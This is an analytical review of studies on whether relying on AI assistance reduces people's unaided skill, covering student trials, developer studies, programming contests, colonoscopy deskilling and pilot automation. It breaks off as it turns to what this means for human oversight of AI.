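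Students with the button also practised less, completing 24% fewer training games, according to Poulidis's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge). If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would cut a 64% gain to about 49%, accounting for 15 of the 34 points between the groups. That assumption is a guess, since students probably learn less from the last game of a long evening than from the first. Still, lost practice could explain a good part of the gap, and a school might recover that part of the improvement by requiring a minimum number of games.

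Poulidis attributes the losses to requests in positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. Requests in very easy or very hard positions had little effect. This explanation is plausible, but students chose when to press the button, so the comparison, like the one between answer-seekers and hint-seekers, may reflect differences between the students themselves. A student who asks for help in positions she could solve may be less patient than one who asks only when she is lost.

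The comparison between more and less motivated students is more reliable, because Poulidis and his colleagues measured motivation by the weekly hours students had spent on chess before the trial. The button harmed the most motivated students much less, though it still held them back. Greater skill did not reduce the harm in the same way, which counts against the idea that only weak players become dependent, at least when help is one click away.

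Students also pressed the button more over time, from about five times per game in the first week to about 11 by week 12. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they knew that this was bad for their chess, and one told the researchers that the button wouldn't win games against people. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that when the researchers asked the button group what kind of training they would want in future, the largest share, 40%, chose no tips.

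This is a problem for preference trials, which typically ask people only once what they want. A student who declines the button at registration may press it on every fourth move in December. Researchers would have to decide which of these choices counts as "choosing AI", and the formulas would produce a different result for each.

The gap between the groups was still there weeks after training ended, so annoyance at losing the button can't explain it. But both groups got better at chess, and the trial had no randomly chosen group that trained without any AI. Glessmer writes that students in both groups improved more than club members who didn't take part, but those members weren't randomly assigned to stay out, and people who sign up for 12 weeks of extra training are probably keener than people who don't. The button therefore seems to have made students learn less than they could have, but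 there is no evidence that it weakened any skill they already had.

### Making students wait

If people ask for help too early, delaying it might help, as Wu and colleagues suggest. Hamsa Bastani suggests a 30-second wait before a hint. But in the logic puzzles, people chose how long to work alone before asking, so the puzzles didn't test the effect of making them wait.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned whether and when students could use an AI tutor. In a Berlin laboratory, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, one could also question a GPT-4-based tutor throughout, and one had to read alone for ten minutes before the tutor became available. Everyone then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the tutor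 and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

In Fischer and colleagues' trial, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 higher than the text-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The first group scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the students who waited (p = 0.066). This is weak evidence that waiting was worse, and it doesn't support the researchers' prediction that the students who waited would do best.

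The wait also changed how students used the tutor. Those who had it from the start began slowly and asked more over time, while those who had to wait sent a burst of longer and more frequent messages as soon as they could, then sent fewer. These bursts may have disrupted learning, as Fischer and colleagues think, but the waiting group also had ten minutes less with the tutor. The trial can't separate the effect of having less help from the effect of getting it later. A fourth group with the tutor for only the first 15 minutes would have separated the two.

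More freedom to use AI went with less learning in the chess trial and, if anything, more in Berlin. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The chess players were trying to practise finding good moves, and the button found them instead. An economics student who asks what a term means still has to understand the answer. The Berlin students also couldn't finish early, whereas chess players could play fewer games. The Berlin test came straight after studying, so it didn't measure whether the knowledge lasted. Gains were larger for students who knew less to begin with and for those who said they procrastinated little. The latter result resembles the chess trial, where motivation protected players' learning.

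### Feedback on one's own reliance

Maier and colleagues tried to change whether people chose to rely on AI, without changing their access to it. In August 2026, they had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then solve six without help. During practice, most had an AI assistant that by default explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if asked.

After each problem, some people got a short message, written by a language model, about how they had just used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. It contained no instruction to ask for less help. Others earned points with no cash value, and got fewer the more they relied on the assistant: 10 for a correct answer without AI or with only general guidance, 5 after asking for an intermediate result, and 1 after asking for the answer.

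| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the answer | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Access to the assistant did no detectable harm. The group with AI alone scored 3 points lower than the group without it, with a 95% interval from about 11 points lower to 5 points higher. That range includes the 6-point loss in the larger of Grace Liu's fraction experiments, so the two trials don't contradict each other. Maier and colleagues also made answers slightly harder to get. Fewer than 40% of the people with AI alone ever asked for an answer, whereas 61% of Liu's AI users said they had mainly wanted answers.

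Feedback reduced the odds that a person would ask for an answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised their odds of solving a test problem (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). These ratios describe a given person, and the differences between group averages look smaller. The two AI groups without feedback asked for answers on about 16% of problems and scored about 60% on the test, compared with about 12% and 66% for the two groups with feedback. Both effects are statistically significant only because Maier and colleagues had predicted their direction and used one-sided tests. People who got feedback did about as well on the test as the group that had no AI.

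It is tempting to conclude that people learned more because they asked for fewer answers. A rough calculation suggests that this is at most part of the story. Among people with AI, asking for answers on 10 percentage points more of the practice problems went with an odds ratio of 0.68 for solving a test problem. Feedback cut requests by about 5 points. If the whole link were causal, a cut of that size would produce an odds ratio of:

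(1 ÷ 0.68)^0.5 ≈ 1.21

On a logarithmic scale, this is a little under half of the odds ratio of 1.51 that Maier and colleagues found. The link is almost certainly not all causal, because people who are bad at fractions have more reason to ask for answers. But the estimate of 1.51 is so uncertain that fewer requests could still explain the entire true effect.

Feedback might also have helped directly, by prompting people to think about whether they had understood each problem. Everyone in the feedback groups received it, including the third or so of people with feedback alone who never used the assistant. Feedback seems less likely to have helped by increasing effort, since people with feedback alone rated their mental effort slightly lower than people with AI alone, both in practice (7.2 against 7.6 out of 9) and on the test (7.5 against 7.8). But these ratings are ambiguous, because a problem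 takes less effort once you know how to solve it.

An experiment could test whether feedback raises scores by reducing requests for answers or in some other way. Researchers would give feedback to half of the people whose assistant provides answers and half of those whose assistant never does. If feedback raised scores equally in both groups, it couldn't be working by reducing those requests.

The points give a further reason for doubt, because they reduced how often people asked for help of any kind (odds ratio 0.39) but didn't raise scores. They may have discouraged people from asking for useful explanations as well as answers. The result is too imprecise to show that the points did harm, but it suggests that getting people to use AI less won't necessarily make them better at the task.

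Maier and colleagues also found traits that went with both less reliance and more skill. Each extra point on a scale of need for cognition, or taste for thinking, went with about half the odds of asking for an answer (odds ratio 0.52) and nearly twice the odds of solving a test problem (1.91). For confidence in doing the task without AI, the odds ratios were 0.32 and 2.39. The survey of Chinese students linked need for cognition only to reliance, because it did not test skill. In this study, the people who asked for the most answers also tended to have traits that go with doing worse without them, as the selection explanation requires. But the answers may still have caused some of their lower scores, since everyone in this analysis had practised with AI available.

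### People who refuse to go without AI

Every trial described so far includes only people who agreed to take part, and this is becoming a serious problem. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced software developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began repeating the study in August 2025, but a growing share of developers didn't want to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI (METR, 2026).

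Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people, but it thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

In the new estimates, AI reduced the time per task by 18% for returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most.

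METR measured speed rather than skill, but a trial that barred some people from using AI for a year, to see whether their reasoning held up better, would also lose the developers who refuse to work without it. The direction of the resulting error would be harder to predict than in METR's study. These developers may be the people whose unaided skills have declined most, so leaving them out would understate the harm. Or they may be experts who hand over routine work and have lost very little skill.

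A two-stage preference trial might keep more developers in the study. If researchers randomly select half of the participants to choose whether to use AI, and randomly split the rest evenly between working with and without it, each person has only a one in four chance of having to work without AI. Some developers would refuse even that, and METR warns that banning people from AI altogether, rather than task by task, makes it harder to recruit them. Researchers could let these developers keep using AI and randomly assign only the rest. They couldn't then estimate the causal effect of AI on those who refused, but they could give everyone an hour-long test without AI at the start and again a year later. They would at least learn how many people refuse, whether those people began with weaker skills, and whether those skills changed.

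METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and researchers could randomize the pay. Suppose they offer a random half of the refusers $200 to work without AI for a month and the other half $5,000. If 10% accept the low offer and 60% the high one, the extra 50% are people who rely on AI heavily but would give it up for $5,000 and not for $200. To find how that month without AI affected them, researchers would take the difference in average test scores between everyone who got the high offer and everyone who got the low one, and divide it by 0.5. This assumes that the money affected scores in no other way.

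## Student skills before and after ChatGPT's release

Developers can refuse to give up AI for an experiment, but they had no say in ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment if it changes what some people can do, or what they can do on some tasks, for reasons unrelated to their abilities.

Comparing students before and after the release isn't enough, because much else changed in those years, including schools' recovery from the pandemic. Researchers therefore look for something the release did not affect and use it to estimate what would have happened anyway. This method is difference-in-differences:

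effect = change in the exposed group − change in the unexposed group

Suppose average scores fall from 70 to 64 at a school whose pupils can use a chatbot, and from 75 to 73 at a school that blocks it. The estimated effect of chatbot access is −6 − (−2) = −4 points. The first school's pupils scored 5 points lower to begin with, but a difference that stays the same cancels out.

The method assumes that the two schools' scores would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Here, that means the first school would also have lost 2 points. If it would instead have lost 5 because its best maths teacher retired, the chatbot lowered its scores by only 1 point. Researchers can check whether the two schools' scores moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the chatbot.

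### Word problems and graph problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems with graph problems, rather than groups of people, using records from the online maths platform ALEKS. McGraw Hill owns ALEKS and employs four of the five researchers. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. Graph problems require them to read a plot and move things around on the screen, so there is no text to paste.

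If students were using chatbots to get through their work, they should have begun to spend less time on word problems than on graph problems. Rismanchian and colleagues tested this with 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025. For each age group, they estimated:

Y = δ + τ + β × (W × T) + u

- Y is the average logarithm of the time students spent on a topic in a given quarter of a year.
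- δ is a constant for each topic, which allows for some topics always taking longer.
- τ is a constant for each quarter, which allows for anything that speeds up or slows down work on all topics alike.
- W is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems.
- T is 0 before ChatGPT's release and then rises by 1 each quarter.
- u is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

So β is the extra change per quarter in the time spent on word problems. For college students it was −0.0284. After eleven quarters, they spent about 27% less time on word problems than they would have if that time had kept pace with time on graph problems (e^(−0.0284 × 11) ≈ 0.73).

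| Age group | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Before ChatGPT's release, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the trends were not quite parallel. If that drift would have continued without ChatGPT, the true falls are about 36% or 37%, larger than those in the table.

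Less time could also mean that students had become better at word problems. To check, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course a student may take. The time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when nobody supervised the test, but didn't change under supervision (interval −3.0% to +3.1%). Students who had become quicker should have been quicker in both settings, so the difference is hard to explain without AI.

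### What students knew without AI

The placement test can help show whether students learned less. It adapts to each student, but one question in 30 is chosen regardless of how well they are doing. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 6,698 supervised answers to 66 such questions. Over eleven quarters, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems (odds ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.56 to 0.98).

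If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, an odds ratio of 0.75 lowers that to about 53%. The ends of the interval give about 46% and 59.5%, so the loss could be large or negligible. Rismanchian and colleagues also shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" among the questions 1,000 times. About 5.6% of the shuffles produced an estimated effect at least as large as the real one, or 2.7% when they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty. This is moderate evidence of a decline.

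Rismanchian and colleagues never sort students into AI users and non-users, so their comparison doesn't depend on who chooses to use AI. Students from the same broad population answer both kinds of problem, so a general fall in ability or motivation should lower performance on both and cancel out. A change in who takes the test could produce the result only if it affected performance on word problems more than on graph problems.

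Changes other than AI might also have hurt performance on word problems more than on other problems. Worse reading after the pandemic, for example, would have this effect. Rismanchian and colleagues reply that in unsupervised tests the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%, and that no single explanation other than AI is likely to produce both that rise and a fall under supervision. But both could happen if students use AI when unsupervised and also read less well than they used to. Response times under supervision stayed steady, which is some evidence against this, since weaker readers would probably take longer.

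Earlier data can't settle the question either. The records of supervised answers begin in the third quarter of 2020, so they cover only nine full quarters before ChatGPT's release. Rismanchian and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends in that period, but they had so few answers that they could easily have missed a divergence.

They also didn't observe anyone using AI, and the study times and the supervised answers come from different groups of students. The lower scores may come from students using AI on the placement test rather than for practice. Students usually take the test unsupervised at first, practise on the platform, and then take it again. If a student uses a chatbot to get her word problems right the first time, the software may mark them as not needing practice. AI would still be the reason she didn't learn them, but supervising the first test might prevent this.

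The 25% figure covers students in general, including any who never used AI for maths, just as the effect of access in a trial does. It suggests that later students failed to develop a skill, which is consistent with the trials in which pupils practised with a chatbot that gave answers. It doesn't show that any student got worse, because different students take the test each year.

Comparing problem types also has a drawback. If AI had weakened students' reasoning in general, they would have done worse on graph problems as well, and the subtraction would have removed that part of the harm from the estimate. The design can detect a decline on the kinds of problems students handed over to AI, but not the wider decline in reasoning that the public worries about.

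### When students choose the date

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months, during which the share using AI rose from almost nothing to about 80%. For each pupil who started using AI, they measured the change in exam scores since the month before the pupil started, and compared it with the change among pupils who never used AI.

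Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Before they started, their scores had been almost the same as those of pupils who never used AI, and had followed the same trend.

That rules out the simplest kind of selection, in which weak pupils take up AI and stay weak, but not a change that happens when pupils start using AI, such as a loss of interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five pupils in the sample had scores fall by more than 20% in six months without using AI. Ordinary slumps are therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, though they could explain some of it. Pupils also reported for themselves when they had started using AI, sometimes years later.

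The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The 20% fall equals 1.4 standard deviations, while the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial lowered scores by 17%, or 0.19 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averages over seven to nine subjects vary less than scores in a single subject, and that their effect is about half as large by the usual measure. This is still more than three times the Turkish effect. Months of outsourced homework could well do more harm than one practice session, but the estimate needs to be confirmed elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

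Teachers can decide when students start using AI, rather than leaving the choice to students. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proof in which one group got an AI tutor before the other. The early group did better on homework until the other group got the tutor too, but neither group's homework gains carried over to exams taken without it.

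Outages also happen at times users don't choose. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study of call-centre workers by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. When the workers' AI assistant was down, those who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned something from its suggestions, although answering customers quickly is a narrow skill.

### Programmers and the qualifying rounds

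Yao's own study uses data from 2018 to 2025 on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for patterns that AI use might produce: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure.

These habits became more common among newcomers than among people who had joined before AI, but ChatGPT may not be the reason. The groups were already diverging before its release, so the assumption of parallel trends fails. The gap in first-attempt successes was also widest on fairly hard problems, which AI was less likely to solve. Yao accepts that AI alone doesn't explain the shift. Some newcomers may test their code more carefully before they submit it.

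Yao then compared the strength of these habits after ChatGPT's release with how much each user's contest rating had risen. Among users whom Yao had not linked to either of two elite contests that ban AI, AI-like habits one standard deviation stronger went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, where the average gain was about 300 points. The difference was about 6 points for people who had entered their first rated contest between 2015 and 2018, which chance could easily explain. It was about 34 points for those who entered after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in June 2021.

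This is what we would expect if AI did the most harm to people who were still learning. But selection could produce the same pattern, and Yao doesn't treat the link as causal. The ratings also don't reliably measure unaided skill, because Codeforces contests take place online without supervision.

The result was different at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where teams of three compete under supervision and without AI. Among the 67 finalists who had started in the AI era, a one-standard-deviation larger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with their team solving about 0.12 more problems (p = 0.055). Teams solved 4.8 problems on average.

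Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, had already removed the people who let AI do their practice for them. An invented example shows how such screening can reverse a link. Suppose 200 programmers want to compete, and a programmer needs a skill of 65 to qualify:

| Programmers | Number | Skill | Qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI users who have it solve the problems | 80 | 40 | No |
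| Heavy AI users who have it explain things | 20 | 80 | Yes |
| Light users, weaker | 50 | 50 | No |
| Light users, stronger | 50 | 70 | Yes |

Among all 200, heavy users average 48 and light users 60. Among those who qualify, heavy users average 80 and light users 70. A study of only the finalists would correctly find that heavy AI use goes with greater skill in that group, while a study of all 200 would correctly find the opposite. This reversal would look the same whether AI had made the 80 programmers weak or they had always been weak.

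Screening may not have caused the difference in Yao's data. Yao compared ratings with the strength of AI-like habits, but compared finals results with the change in those habits. The change in habits had no clear link to ratings on Codeforces, so the two results may differ partly because the measures do. Finalists also have coaches and teammates, who may stop them from using AI badly. Scores from the earliest qualifying rounds would be a better test, because they include the people who are later screened out.

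## Endoscopists and pilots when the automation is off

Skill loss is easier to test for in experienced doctors and airline pilots than in students and new programmers, who may never have formed the skill. The doctors and pilots learned to work unaided years ago, so if they now do worse with the automation off, they may have lost some of that ability.

### Four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything suspicious on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

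Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with examinations on AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system.

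Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points. The confidence interval follows from the counts:

standard error = √(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 648) ≈ 2.3 points

95% interval = −6.0 ± 1.96 × 2.3, or about −10.5 to −1.6 points

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. So is the self-selection that biases surveys, because the centres introduced the software for everyone and switched it on according to a timetable. The same 19 doctors appear in both periods, so any lasting differences between them cancel out. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed that winter.

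Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and slightly more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69, so these differences explain almost none of the drop in detection. The adjustment couldn't fully account for why patients came, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

A bigger change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to examine people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors may have been rushed or tired. People from the waiting list may also have been less urgent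 cases, with fewer adenomas to find. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

It isn't certain that the workload really did nearly double. The counts for each centre, some of which can be worked out by subtraction, look odd:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, AI off | Change in points (before rounding) |
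|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Four centres each contributed almost exactly 200 examinations from before AI was introduced. Such similar totals would be a strange coincidence if the centres had included every eligible patient from those months. If they instead stopped counting at about 200, the rise in workload may have been smaller than it seems.

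Detection fell at all four centres, which is some evidence against a purely local cause, such as one doctor's low detection rate that winter. The size of the fall varied between centres by about as much as chance would produce, so the results don't show that the best centres have the most to lose. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a bigger difference than chance would usually produce. But Budzyń and colleagues split the data in several ways, so one split was more likely to stand out by luck, and this one rests on only five women. Some of the women's fall may also reflect an unusually high detection rate in autumn followed by a normal one in winter.

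The best clue is that doctors also found adenomas in fewer patients on days when the software was on (25.3%) than before AI was introduced (28.4%), though that gap could be chance (odds ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.63 to 1.02). In an earlier randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. So something may have lowered detection on AI days as well. Deskilling could do that if doctors had stopped searching carefully and the software didn't make up for it. A change in patients or workload is a simpler explanation, because it would affect detection with or without the software.

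### What a comparison centre would add

Centres that never got the software would show how much detection changed anyway. Subtracting their change, as in the difference-in-differences studies of students, could shrink the Polish estimate or enlarge it. The comparison figures here are invented:

| Detection at centres without AI | Their change | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 28% before, 28% after | 0 | −6 − 0 = −6 points |
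| 28% before, 24% after | −4 | −6 − (−4) = −2 points |
| 28% before, 30% after | +2 | −6 − 2 = −8 points |

Comparison centres would also add their own chance variation. If they were as large as the four Polish centres and their detection rate didn't change, the interval would run from about −12 points to just above zero. A convincing study would therefore need a comparison group and many more patients.

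The US Veterans Health Administration gave computer-aided detection devices to randomly selected hospitals and clinics (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*). *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports the results from more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without, so the devices seem to have added about 4.9 percentage points.

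This measures how well doctors do with AI available, not how well they do unaided. The network could measure their unaided performance by switching the devices off for a few randomly chosen weeks and comparing detection in those weeks with detection at the facilities that never had them.

### Lost skill or a lapse in attention

Even if AI did cause the fall in detection rates in Poland, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose an ability in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when detection software was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's markers might keep waiting when it is off.

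Several doctors responded in the same journal. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise spotting adenomas less and focus more on tasks the software can't do, such as exposing the whole surface of the colon. That is possible, but the study didn't measure how well they did those tasks. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as generating a hypothesis rather than settling the question.

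If the problem is a habit of waiting for the software, it should fade once doctors work without it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

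| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' detection fell by 1.1 points between the first and last phases. The calculation used for the Polish centres gives an interval from about −4.9 to +2.7 points, so a lasting loss of 6 points is unlikely in this group, but a smaller loss is plausible. The result is also a weak test of reliance, because some of these doctors may have ignored the software and so would have no reason to get worse without it. The software didn't improve their detection even while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them disliked it.

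The less experienced doctors did benefit from the software. After they stopped using it, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start, allowing for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). But the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, so the doctors had more practice by then, and their patients were older, which raises detection. Either change could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

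Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, which would reconcile their results with the Polish ones. But the results would look the same if AI had never caused deskilling in Poland. To distinguish these explanations, a study needs to measure unaided work both between days of AI use and after AI has been withdrawn.

### Three years in Yokohama

The longest study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), took place at a single hospital in Japan, where half of the endoscopy rooms had detection software from 2021 to 2023. It matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 examined without it, and found that unaided detection did not decline over the three years. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) matched the patients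 on age, sex, reason for the examination and how clean the bowel was. Doctors found adenomas in 40.5% of patients examined with the software and 32.4% of those examined without it.

The rooms without software can't serve as a control group for testing whether using the software weakens doctors, because the same doctors worked in both kinds of room. The 8-point gap between the rooms shows how much the software helps. The study's evidence on weakening is the trend in unaided work, as in the Polish study.

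Okumura and colleagues followed that trend with a running score called a CUSUM, where lower is better. In a simple version with a target of 25%, a doctor's score drops by 0.75 whenever she finds an adenoma in a patient and rises by 0.25 whenever she doesn't. If she finds adenomas in exactly a quarter of her patients, the score ends where it started. If she finds them in 16 of 50, it falls by 3.5. Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived did increasingly well on this kind of score, while the others showed no clear change.

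A running score can reveal a slow drift that a few examinations would not show, but it compares doctors with a fixed standard rather than with their own past performance. A doctor whose detection rate fell from 40% to 33% would still beat a 25% target, though her score would improve more slowly. Over three years, doctors could also get better for other reasons, which could hide some harm from AI.

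Two British doctors, Henry and East, pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that invasive cancers made up 1.8% of findings without the software and 0.7% with it, while the most abnormal adenomas made up 4.6% without it and 3.0% with it. They suggested that the software may distract doctors from dangerous growths by pointing out trivial ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching had not accounted for.

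Part of the gap seems to be an artefact of how the percentages were calculated. The reply also gives counts of 79 of the most abnormal adenomas and 31 cancers without the software, and 72 and 16 with it. These fit the percentages only if the totals are about 1,700 and 2,400, which are presumably the numbers of growths found, not of patients. Software that finds many extra small adenomas will lower the percentage of growths that are dangerous even if it misses nothing. Per patient, the most abnormal adenomas were about equally common in both groups. The difference in cancers remains, and if it arose because the two groups had different kinds of patients, they were less well matched than they seemed.

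An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. It also notes that the study covered only one centre and that the team included developers of the software. The editorial wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors were experienced.

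| Country | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 | On days between AI days, for 3 months | Fell by 6 points |
| Japan | 53 | In rooms without AI, for 3 years | Did not decline |
| Norway | 13 | After AI had gone | No significant change |

None of the three studies had a group of doctors who never used AI. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on all three, so differing expectations among the researchers are unlikely to explain the results. The Japanese study covers a much longer period, and the Polish one covers more hospitals. Together, the studies make a large, permanent loss of skill from this kind of software unlikely, but they don't rule out a small or temporary one.

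### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors cite airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades, as a case where it has diminished manual skills. Their source is *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots make few landings a month, and Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that lack of recent practice had reduced their skill.

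Haslbeck and Hoermann chose the pilots at random, but nobody assigned those pilots to fleets at random. Many airlines let senior pilots pick their aircraft and routes first, so long-haul crews may be older, with more total experience and perhaps slower reactions. Someone who loves flying by hand might also prefer four short flights a day to one long one. They tested captains and first officers from both fleets, so rank alone can't explain the difference, but a preference for hand-flying could still explain part of it.

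Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots*, measured recent flying directly and found that it was related to how pilots moved the controls. This comes closer to measuring practice, but it doesn't rule out selection, because pilots often have some choice about when to turn the autopilot off. A pilot who doubts her own handling may leave it on, much as people who doubt their memory set more reminders.

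Seniority could also help researchers separate practice from selection. If an airline moves its 40 most senior applicants to long-haul aircraft, the 40th and 41st may have joined within weeks of each other and differ very little. Researchers could compare pilots just above and below the cut-off, using results from the simulator checks they already take regularly, both before and after the move.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising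 that an instrument had failed.

Every pilot did both kinds of task, so differences between pilots can't explain why they did better on one kind than the other. But nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so some may never have been good at navigating without a map. The thinking tasks may also have been harder. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks. That could mean staying engaged preserves the skill, or that more attentive pilots are better at these tasks anyway.

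The two simulator studies seem to disagree about hand-flying, perhaps only because they used different standards. A pilot can drift further from the ideal path than she once did and still land safely, so her skill can be both "mostly intact" and measurably worse.

In both fields, noticing and keeping track seem to deteriorate more easily than trained movements. The Polish doctors still reached the far end of the colon in about 99% of examinations after AI arrived, but their detection of adenomas fell. This is weaker evidence than the pilots' results, because the software never steers the camera, so the doctors kept practising that skill on every patient. The pilots had handed over both the flying and the thinking, and their flying seems to have declined less than their thinking.

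## What the evidence implies for human oversight of AI

People who oversee an AI system have to do what the pilots in the simulator found hardest: keep track of what the automation is doing and notice when it goes wrong. The worry that reliance on AI will weaken oversight rests on three claims:

1. Relying on AI lowers people's unaided skill.
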